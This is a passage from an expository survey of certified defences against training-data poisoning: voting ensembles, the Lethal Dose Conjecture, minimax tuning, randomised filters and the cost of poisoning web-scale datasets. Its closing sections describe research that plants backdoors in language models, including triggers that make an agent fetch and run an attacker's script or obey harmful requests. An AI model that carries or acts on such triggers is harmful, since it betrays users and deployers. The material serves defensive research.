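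These certificates still assume that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and ties go to the leader, so the attacker has to change three votes. The usual certificate covers two flips. If each of the seven leading models needs at least 40 flips to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 120, and the certificate covers 119.

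The attacker will corrupt the combination of models that requires the fewest label flips, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues show how to find it quickly. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this calculation certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than using 1,000 parts with the usual count. With ten parts instead of 1,000, each model could train on 100 times as many labels. The main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the exact calculation possible. For ordinary networks, the method can use the looser parameter limits from Abstract Gradient Training.

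### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Protecting a model without giving up much accuracy seems to depend on how few examples it needs to learn. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that this number limits every defence.

For a given test input, let n be the size of the smallest clean training set from which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can make any learner with a training set of size N do no better than a random guess on that input by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always predicts "cat".

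If the best learner needs 1,000 clean examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is some constant times 50. If the best learner needs only 100, the limit is ten times higher. The conjecture does not give the constant, so it describes how the limit grows but not its exact value.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three kinds of task:

- Each class has a single input, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to which input. With k classes, learning takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training set defeats any defence.
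- The inputs have nothing to do with one another, so the learner has to memorise each label. With m inputs, the figures are m examples and 1/m of the training set.
- Each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

They also give a more general argument, similar to the earlier one about two overlapping bell curves. Suppose two possible tasks have different correct answers for the same input, and their data distributions differ by a small share δ. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, while an attacker can make them look identical by changing a share δ of the data. Proving the conjecture in general would also require showing that every task needing n examples has a rival task whose data distribution differs from its own by a share on the order of 1/n.

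*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) likewise treats the conjecture as proved only in special cases, and points out that it concerns targeted attacks. In these attacks, the attacker picks one input in advance, so the conjecture doesn't directly limit defences against attacks on overall accuracy.

If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A defender with N training examples can give each model the n examples that the best learner needs, which allows about N/n models. If the vote has a clear lead, the prediction survives a constant fraction of N/n changes. To tolerate more poison, the defender would need a learner that needs less data.

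Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which trains models on altered copies of each image. With better-chosen alterations, models matched their old accuracy using half the data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third on GTSRB. The defender could therefore split the data into more parts without weakening the individual models. At similar certified accuracy, the vote tolerated about twice as many changes to the training data on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

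Augmentation may not explain all of the improvement, because the new CIFAR-10 models also made 600 passes through their data instead of 200 and used a different learning rate and batch size. A defender could also use a better learner to raise clean accuracy rather than to tolerate more poison. The experiment did not reduce accuracy further, but it started from defences that had already lost a lot of it.

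Another result fits the conjecture. Nearest-neighbour defences, which classify an image by the labels of the most similar training images, had tolerated more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when low clean accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour rule as the learner inside the voting scheme, with the same hand-designed image features, the difference largely disappeared.

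Learners that need fewer labels also help on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) finds that plain partitioning does badly on these networks because labels are scarce. Letting the models label more data for themselves and for one another brought clean accuracy back to roughly 70% to 80% and raised certified accuracy. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data could usually be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were certified against even one change.

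### A test on 1.28 million images

Most of these experiments used small datasets. Wang and Feizi tried voting on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all the images got 52.5% of test images right.

| Parts | Largest possible certificate | Clean accuracy | Correct class among the top 100 guesses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
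| 1 | none | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours |
| 3 | 1 change | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours |
| 7 | 3 changes | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours |
| 16 | 8 changes | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours |

With three parts, the defender loses 16.6 points of accuracy and gets a guarantee against one inserted or deleted image, but only when the vote is unanimous. The loss is much smaller if the correct class only has to be among 100 guesses. Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts by training one model on a small fraction of the data. If its accuracy is close to the target, the defender can use parts of that size. On this dataset, voting was only 3 to 8 points more accurate than a single model trained on the same fraction.

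Voting can be used without slowing training. Wang and Feizi trained narrower networks on the smaller parts of the data, and total training time fell. The narrowing alone probably caused little of the lost accuracy, since halving the width of the single model lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 points. Classifying new images took longer, though. With small batches, 16 models took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took 15 seconds.

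Voting can also stop attacks much larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger in 1,281 training images. The backdoor worked on 67% of test images with a single model and on 0.35% with voting among 16 models. Each of the 16 was trained on a separate part of the data with only about 80 poisoned images, apparently too few to learn such a subtle trigger. A larger patch was harder to stop. With 128 poisoned images, it still worked 84% of the time against the 16-model vote, compared with 95% against the single model.

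*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has language models vote on each piece of text in turn. The attacker tried to inject a chosen subject into the models' answers by manipulating 10% of the preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer). For one subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against 20 voting models. These results cover only one existing attack, so they are weaker evidence than a certificate.

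### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model can need very few new examples to learn a task, which the conjecture implies should make it easier to protect. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests this with models such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the list for a photograph of a dog is close to the list for the words "a photo of a dog". To adapt CLIP to a new task, the defender collects a few labelled images for each class, some of which an attacker may have altered.

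The LeFCert method uses a trimmed mean instead of a vote. For each class, it measures the distances from the test image to that class's labelled images, discards the largest and smallest, and adds up the rest. It then adds a term for the image's distance to the class's name, with a weight also computed from trimmed distances. It predicts the class with the smallest total.

If the distances to a class's five images are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the method discards the two smallest and two largest, it keeps 0.4. An attacker who alters one image can only move the kept value to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. LeFCert calculates such limits for both parts of the score. It certifies the prediction if the predicted class keeps the smallest total however the attacker divides the altered images among the classes.

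With five classes and ten images per class from the CIFAR-FS dataset, LeFCert's clean accuracy was 98%. FCert, an earlier trimmed-mean method that ignored the class names, reached 88%, and a nearest-neighbour defence reached 80%. On another dataset, with three altered images, which would be 6% of a 50-image set, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 92% and FCert's was 70%. Deep Partition Aggregation certified half the test images against insertions and deletions of at most 0.85% of the training set. Checking five test images took less than a second.

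A variant of LeFCert assumes the attacker must use the same poisoned images against every test image. With four poisoned images on CIFAR-FS, it certified 94% of predictions, compared with 37% for FCert, which assumes the attacker can choose new poison for each test image. Some of that difference comes from the variant's restriction on the attacker, which is more realistic.

These percentages are fairly rough. In the standard test, Lai and colleagues drew ten small tasks with one test image per class, so with five classes each percentage is based on 50 predictions, and a single image changes it by 2 percentage points.

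The classifier also gets most of its information from CLIP's original training data, which the certificate assumes the attacker did not touch. Poisoned labelled images could not affect a classifier that used only the class names, although it would usually be less accurate. LeFCert relies partly on those names, so its small loss of accuracy depends on trusting CLIP's much larger dataset.

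## Can a defence be tuned between the worst case and the typical case?

The minimax rule does not account for how often attacks occur, while the Bayesian approach requires a probability of attack that few defenders can estimate well. Several methods fall between the two, and most have a setting that the defender can adjust to bring the method closer to one or the other.

### A limit on the worst case

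Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a rule for people who have some relevant experience but don't fully trust it. They use the experience to guess how likely each situation is, and minimise the average loss under that guess. But they consider only procedures whose worst-case loss is close to the minimax value. If R(s, δ) is the expected loss of procedure δ in situation s, π is the guessed distribution and c is the extra worst-case loss they will accept, the rule is

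$$\min_{\delta}\ \int R(s,\delta)\,d\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{s}R(s,\delta)\ \le\ \min_{\delta'}\max_{s}R(s,\delta')+c$$

Setting c to zero gives the minimax rule, and a very large c gives the ordinary Bayesian one.

Suppose a factory tests 100 light bulbs to estimate what share of a batch is faulty. The obvious estimate is the faulty share of the sample. The minimax estimate under squared-error loss is the number of faulty bulbs in the sample plus 5, divided by 110. Its typical error is 4.5 percentage points whatever the true share is. The obvious estimate has a typical error of 5.0 points if half the bulbs are faulty, but only 2.2 points if 5% are. A manager whose earlier batches were about 5% faulty would do much better with the obvious estimate, and the rule allows it once the limit on typical error is raised from 4.5 to 5 points.

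The same rule works for the invented defences A, B and C, which have error rates of 5%, 7% and 12% with no attack, and 40%, 20% and 15% under the worst one. C is the minimax choice because its worst-case error is the lowest. A company that accepts a worst-case error of up to 20% can choose between B and C, and B has the lower expected error if attacks come in fewer than half of months. If they come in 1% of months, choosing B instead of A adds 1.8 percentage points of expected error, while choosing C adds 6.7.

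Under this cap, the company still has to guess whether the probability of an attack is above or below 50%, but it doesn't need a more precise estimate. Even if the guess is wrong, or the attacker responds to the choice of defence, the worst-case error is still 20%.

Relaxing the cap from 15% to 20% reduces the error with no attack by 5 points, but relaxing it from 20% to 40% reduces that error by only another 2. A company that can draw up such a table should probably stop near the point where relaxing the cap further barely reduces the error.

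Of the three, only C meets a cap of 17.5%, but the company can also choose between B and C by tossing a coin. Its average error is then 9.5% with no attack and 17.5% under the worst attack, even if the attacker sees how the coin lands. This meets the cap only on average, because half the time the company will be using B, and the worst attack then causes 20% error. A company that can't tolerate more than 17.5% in any single month has to use C.

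### Minimax regret

Another rule needs neither a probability nor a cap. Regret is the difference between the error of the chosen defence and the lowest error that any available defence would have had in the same situation. Minimax regret picks the defence whose largest regret is smallest. For A, B and C, the regrets in percentage points are:

| Defence | No attack | Worst attack | Largest regret |
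|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret selects B. Choosing B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time does slightly better, with an average regret of 3.5 points whether or not an attack occurs. Unlike the minimax rule, minimax regret also counts the 7 points that C loses in a month without an attack.

The weakness of this rule is that its choice can depend on defences the company doesn't use. Suppose a fourth defence, D, has 12.5% error with or without an attack. The best possible result under attack is now 12.5%, so the largest regrets become 27.5 for A, 7.5 for B, 7 for C and 7.5 for D. The rule switches from B to C, although their error rates haven't changed.

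### A weight on the certificate

A defender can also add the two losses, with the worst-case loss multiplied by a weight κ (a new use of the letter). Of the invented defences, A has the lowest total if κ is below 0.1, B if κ is between 0.1 and 1, and C if κ is above 1. These thresholds correspond to the earlier break-even probabilities of 9% and 50%, because κ plays the same part as the odds of an attack.

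Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use this approach to choose training settings. They don't know the true worst-case loss, so they use a certificate instead. If h stands for the settings, b for the expected clean loss and c for the certified upper bound on the loss under attack, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b(h)+\kappa\,c(h)\,\big]$$

where the average is over a collection of similar learning tasks. Because c is an upper bound, a loose certificate gives the worst case more influence than the value of κ suggests. Bose and colleagues didn't derive κ from a probability of attack. They tuned it using the loss on a separate validation set.

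Their attacker is stronger than the one most certificates assume, who prepares all the poison before training starts. Many systems keep learning from their users, so in this version the model updates after every new example, and each example has a probability ε of coming from the attacker. The attacker has seen every earlier state of the model and can choose whichever example would do the most harm next, as long as it belongs to a fixed set, such as feature vectors with a length of at most 1.

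Trying every strategy for such an attacker would be hopeless, because each choice affects all the later ones. Bose and colleagues avoid this by bounding the average loss over a long run. They choose a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. If this number stays within limits, its rises and falls cancel out over time, so adding the expected change in λ to the loss at each step doesn't alter the long-run average. The average loss therefore can't exceed

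$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

where θ is the current model, ℓ its loss, z the attacker's example and θ′ the model after the next update. The defender has to find only the single worst combination of model and example.

Suppose a program keeps a running estimate, θ, of an average, and each new value moves θ a tenth of the way towards that value. The clean values average 0. The attacker supplies 5% of the values, each a number z no greater than 10, and wants θ to be as high as possible, so the loss is θ. Let λ = 10θ. The next value is 0.05z on average, so λ changes by 0.05z − θ on average. Adding the loss, θ, leaves 0.05z, which is at most 0.5. The estimate will therefore be at most 0.5 too high on average, however the attacker reacts. An attacker who sends 10 every time reaches this bound, so it can't be improved.

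Any suitable λ gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes it loose. Bose and colleagues search for λ among quadratic functions, which keeps the calculation manageable for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. The bound covers only the long-run average loss, so the loss can exceed it at particular moments.

Calculating the certificate also requires clean data, which a defender may not have for their own task. Bose and colleagues therefore average over similar tasks. To prepare a classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, they looked for the learning rate and regularisation strength that did best on average across four other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. These settings may work poorly for a task unlike the ones used to choose them.

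The experiments tested the method on pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, with poisoning budgets of 1% to 5%. A pretrained network first turned each picture into a list of features, which was then reduced to 30 numbers. Only the linear classifier that used those numbers was open to poisoning. Three attacks, two of which reacted to the model during training, all did less damage than the certificate allowed. A valid certificate has to pass this test, but the result doesn't show how much more damage the best possible attack would do.

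Another experiment by Bose and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of language model answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Developers use ratings like these to train a reward model, which then scores new answers while they train a language model. Bose and colleagues again used a fixed pretrained network and a linear model on 30 features. They found that badly chosen settings left the reward model open to attack, and that they could identify these settings from the certificates. They certified the average loss of the linear reward model. The certificate doesn't cover the pretrained network or the behaviour of a language model trained with those rewards, and they leave deep learning to future work.

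Bose and colleagues' experiment on estimating averages is harder to interpret. The defence added random noise to each update, and they report that it did significantly better under attack than no defence. In their printed formulas, though, adding noise raises both the clean loss and the certificate. An attacker could also ignore the noise, which would then only add to the error. The gain may be real in those tests, but the formulas don't explain it.

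### A filter that changes at random

A filter that discards examples far from the centre of their class can be tuned by changing its radius. A smaller radius limits how strong the poison can be but discards more genuine data. An attacker who knows the radius does best by placing the poison just inside it.

Ou and Samavi model the choice of radius as a game in which the defender's loss includes both the damage from the poison and the harm from discarding genuine data. If the defender starts with a loose filter, the attacker puts the poison at its edge. The defender can then remove all the poison by tightening the filter slightly, so the attacker moves the poison inwards. This continues until further tightening would discard too much genuine data. The defender then prefers to loosen the filter again, and the attacker moves the poison back out.

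The defender can stop this cycle by choosing among several radii at random. Poison near the centre always gets through but does little harm, while poison farther out does more harm but gets through only when the filter is loose. Ou and Samavi show that, at equilibrium, the defender chooses the radii with probabilities that make the attacker gain equally from poison at the edge of any of the filters. For instance, if poison at the outer edge does twice as much damage as poison at the inner edge, it should get through half the time.

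They tested this on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, by training a linear classifier on 70% of them and letting the attacker control 20% of the training data. Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, gives the result for the best fixed filter:

| Filter | Share of data discarded | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed radius tested | 20% | 84.8% |
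| Two radii | 5.8% or 15.7%, with nearly equal probability | 85.6% |
| Three radii | 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3%, each a third of the time | 86.1% |

Adding a fourth or fifth radius made little difference.

The improvement of 1.3 points is about 18 of the 1,381 test emails, so chance may account for much of it. The fixed filters also seem to have been spaced 10 percentage points apart in how much data they discarded, and one that discarded, say, 15% might have done better than any in the comparison. The probabilities may also be only approximate. The two-radius filter would be in equilibrium if poison at the outer edge did about twice as much damage as poison at the inner edge. For the three-radius filter to be in equilibrium, poison at the outer edge would have to do three times as much damage, although the edges are in almost the same places.

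In Ou's later tests, the defender had some clean data for setting up the filter, and the score was accuracy minus 0.2 points for every 1% of genuine data discarded. On Spambase, the best random filter scored 82.6% and the best fixed one 81.8%. The random filter was less accurate (82.7% compared with 83.5%), but it scored higher because it discarded only 0.9% of the genuine data instead of 8.7%. With a small enough penalty for discarding data, the fixed filter would have scored higher. For some other kinds of filter, such as one that discards examples the model fits badly, Ou's algorithm returned a fixed setting.

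The argument for randomising depends on several assumptions. One, which Ou and Samavi make, is that poison barely moves the centre if the defender calculates the centre robustly and the share of poison is small. But 20% is not a small share, and Ou later acknowledged that poison can move the centre significantly, as it did in Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments.

The defender also needs to know how much damage poison does at each distance and how much accuracy falls when the filter discards genuine data. Ou and Samavi estimated both from their tests of fixed filters, which they describe as a limitation. A defender with only suspect data would have to borrow these figures from another dataset. The radius must also stay secret until the attacker has sent the poison. If it leaks, the average result is no better than that of the best fixed filter. By contrast, the 17.5% figure for the coin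 toss between B and C was for an attacker who knew the outcome.

A defender who retrains every week can draw a new filter at random each time, and over a year will get roughly the average result. A defender who trains only one model draws once, and may get the loose filter when the poison is strong.

### Differential privacy and simulated poison

Differential privacy was designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but it also limits poisoning. It requires randomness in training. In its basic form, changing any one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^α, where a smaller α means stronger privacy. If an attacker changes m examples, the expected loss is therefore at most e^{αm} times its value on clean data.

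Suppose the expected error on clean data is 5% and α is 0.01. With 10 changed examples, the guaranteed limit is 5.5%, and with 100 it is 13.6%. With 300, it is above 100%, so it is no longer useful. To guarantee that 300 changes at most double the error, α would have to be about 0.0023. At α = 1, which would count as strong privacy for a neural network, three changes are enough to push the limit above 100%.

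The usual way to make a neural network private is to clip each example's gradient, as in Abstract Gradient Training, and then add random noise to hide its remaining influence. The defender can adjust the amount of noise, but the noise affects training even when there is no poison. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that earlier work found that the noise provides most of the protection against poisoning, and that private training significantly reduces performance. They attribute the loss to a requirement that covers every possible change to the data, not only realistic poison. Attackers can also adapt by applying the same clipping and noise while they design the poison. Such an attack doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows a lot of damage once m is large.

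Geiping and colleagues propose training the model on simulated poison instead. Their method is for targeted attacks and backdoors, where the attacker alters training images slightly. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into images that will act as poison and images that will act as the attacker's targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
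3. Run a known poisoning attack for a few steps, altering the first group so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong label.
4. Train the model on both groups with their original labels.

The model is therefore trained repeatedly to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. Geiping and colleagues adapted one attack that normally takes 250 steps and ran it for only 5. A short attack can still be effective because the program can use the actual model as it trains, while a real attacker has to prepare the poison on a substitute model.

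The defender can adjust how far the simulated attack may alter each image and what share of the batch acts as poison. In one special case, the simulated attack lays a faint copy of a target over each poison image, which is the same as mixup, a common form of data augmentation.

Geiping and colleagues report that their method withstood attacks designed to get around it and balanced accuracy and protection better than private training. It also did better than standard adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images to prepare it for manipulated inputs. But these results come from tests against particular attacks, and the method has no certificate. It protects against a new attack only if the simulated ones were similar enough. The limit from differential privacy holds for any attack, but it may be too weak to help.

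A certificate can lower clean accuracy only slightly when it covers only small changes. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports an accuracy loss of 0.5% when adapting a pretrained model to a new task. Its certificate allows the attacker to move each poisoned image by a distance of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel colour image moves each value by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Rose and Oprea's backdoor certificates covered distances ten times as large, on a different dataset, but the noise they needed always lowered clean accuracy.

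### When the amount of poison is unknown

Many of these settings, such as Huber's cut-off, depend on the attack budget. Ou and Samavi's algorithm likewise requires an estimate of how many points are poisoned. Defenders seldom know the budget, but they can still estimate an average well without it.

*All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) applies a general technique called Lepski's method. The defender lists possible budgets from about 28% downwards, each a fixed fraction of the one before. For each budget, the defender calculates a robust estimate and a margin of error that holds if the poison is within that budget. The method then picks the smallest budget whose range of possible values is consistent with the ranges for all the larger ones.

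Suppose 5% of the data is poison, and the smallest budget on the list that covers it is 7%. The ranges for 7% and above will then very probably all contain the true average, so they overlap, and the method will pick 7% or a smaller budget. If it picks a smaller one, that budget's range overlaps the 7% range and is no wider, so the two estimates are at most twice the 7% margin apart. The 7% estimate is within one margin of the truth, so the final error is at most three times the margin the defender could have had by knowing to use 7%.

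This threefold increase applies to the guarantee, and the actual error may rise by less. The adaptive version also loses some accuracy in the typical case, because it does not match the best possible accuracy in very large samples, as the estimator with a known budget does.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, leave the budget out of the calculation. They compare possible distributions two at a time. For each pair, they take the set of outcomes that are more likely under the first distribution than under the second, and check which distribution better predicts the share of the data in that set. Poison making up a fraction ε of the data can change that share by at most about ε, so it can reverse the result only when the two predictions are close. The resulting estimators achieve the minimax rate for several problems, including some kinds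 of regression, although a rate leaves out constant factors.

*Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) splits the data into groups and gives less weight to the groups whose values vary most, since an extreme outlier increases the variation in its group. The defender normally needs to know the number of outliers to decide how many groups to use. An adaptive version removes this need by checking whether the variation within the groups agrees with a separate estimate of how much clean data should vary.

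Knowing how accurate the estimate is is much harder. Suppose 10,000 observations look like clean normal data with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They could also consist of about 8,000 genuine observations with an average of 0.05 and 2,000 poisoned ones chosen to make the combined data look clean. The two cases differ only beyond about 4.5 standard deviations, where a sample of this size usually has no observations. A confidence interval that is valid with up to 20% poison must therefore include 0.05, even if all the data is clean. The ordinary 95% interval extends only 0.02 on either side. With a million observations, the ordinary interval shrinks to 0.002 on either side, but the attacker could still hide a shift of about 0.043.

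*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) gives the general result for single numbers. When ε is unknown, the shortest valid interval has a length proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

while the error of the best estimate is proportional to 1/√n + ε. To halve the first term of the interval's length, a defender with 10,000 observations would need 10,000 trillion. When ε is known, the defender can work out a valid interval directly from the error bound of a robust estimate. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) knew of no earlier method that could produce a valid interval in this setting without that information.

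Limiting what the attacker can change makes estimation easier but doesn't remove this problem. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers data in which each example has inputs and a measured outcome, and only the outcomes are corrupted, without regard to the inputs. More data then keeps improving the estimate even if nearly all the outcomes are corrupted, but not knowing how many are corrupted still makes the confidence intervals significantly longer.

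A defender can therefore often choose a good estimator without knowing the budget, but can't use the same data to give a tight guarantee of its accuracy. For that, the defender has to use other information, such as who can contribute data and how much, to set a limit on the amount of poison.

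## How large an attack should the guarantee cover?

A defender has no guarantee if the real attack exceeds the certificate's budget, but setting the budget far above any attack that comes sacrifices clean accuracy unnecessarily. The choice of budget can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When 50 models voted on CIFAR-10 images, a better voting scheme raised certified accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while increasing the budget from 10 changes to 50 cut certified accuracy from 46% to zero.

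Defenders can state the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training data, as a number of examples, or as the time over which the attacker can act. An attacker with 300 messages controls 3% of a training set of 10,000 messages but only 0.03% of a set of one million. Proofs about averages mostly use fractions, whereas an attacker's money and accounts usually limit the number of examples they can poison.

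### What it costs to poison web-scale data

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on them has to download the images. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year.

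For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. With the same budget, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of about 100,000 face images. That fraction is about twelve times larger, but it amounts to only about 600 images.

A successful attack needed far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack got a chosen image flagged as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The simulation used only domains that together cost at most $1,000. Because the attacker could not edit the captions, it also used only images whose captions already suited the attack.

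Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and recorded more than 800 downloads of these lists, each of which they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for images that had changed after a domain got a new owner, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The prices are therefore evidence of how much data an attacker could poison, but not of how often anyone tries.

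Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Many training sets use its regular snapshots, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if editors revert it on the live site minutes later. From the timing of past snapshots and the speed of past corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

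The defender can sometimes reduce the size of the attack instead of tolerating it. If the list includes a checksum (a short code computed from the file) for every image, the downloader can reject any image that has changed. This stops the expired-domain attack but also discards good data. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals, because websites resize and re-encode them. For Wikipedia, waiting a day before finalising a snapshot would let editors catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes.

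### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from so much text that even a small fraction of it is a huge number of documents. Until recently, this suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this idea by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

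The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

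With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and its effect on the 13-billion-parameter model was about the same as on the smallest one. With 100 documents, it did not work in the experiments.

In further tests, the researchers continued training an existing model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

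One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to change what the model learns from the poisoned text. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

The gibberish backdoor does little harm by itself. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a much larger model leak data.

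### Harder backdoors need more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% was poison, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

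With 0.1% poison, success depended heavily on the trigger and on the way the attacker wrote the documents:

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path containing a company's name | State the rule in ordinary prose | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | File path containing a company's name | State the rule in ordinary prose | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | File path containing a company's name | State the rule in ordinary prose | 92.7% |
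| 4 billion | File path containing a company's name | Imitate a conversation with an agent | 3.2% |
| 4 billion | Rare string of characters | State the rule in ordinary prose | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare-string trigger, with one run at each level. The attack succeeded 20.0% of the time with about 500,000 poisoned documents in the run they used for comparison, 0.8% with 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500. The higher rate at 2,500 than at 50,000 is probably due to chance.

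These results limit what a defender can conclude from the figure of 250 documents, but they don't contradict it. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their fraction of the data always changed together, and the experiment can't show which mattered. It does suggest that the number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, since 50,000 documents barely worked for one backdoor while 250 were enough for another. A defender who sets the budget at 250 documents is therefore assuming a particular attack.

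### One attack in two units

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The next table shows what fraction of each training set that is, and how many documents of the same length would fit into a budget of 0.1%. The largest training set is an invented example.

| Training text | 250 documents as a fraction | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
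| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | about 9 million |

Suppose a developer could prove that poison making up 0.1% of the text raises the 13-billion-parameter model's average loss by at most 1%. The guarantee would cover more than 600 times as many documents as the attack used. But it would limit only the average loss on ordinary text, so the backdoor could still work.

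A fraction is a more natural unit when the attacker wants to damage overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, approximately followed

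$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a simple theory where the best model changes smoothly with the poison, the exponent a is 2, so cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a ten-thousandth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. For one setting of that model, a is 3/2 when data are plentiful and 2/3 when they are scarcer relative to the number of dimensions. The same hundredfold cut reduces the damage to a thousandth in the first case but only to about a twentieth in the second. A defender who extrapolates from a large test attack to a small real one could therefore greatly underestimate the damage.

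To rule out a backdoor, the defender needs a guarantee for individual inputs that covers as many documents as the attacker might add. With voting, 250 added documents could switch 250 votes, so the defender would need at least 500 models that all agree. If the models shared the 260 billion tokens equally, each would have enough text for only about 26 million parameters under the same 20-token rule, instead of 13 billion.

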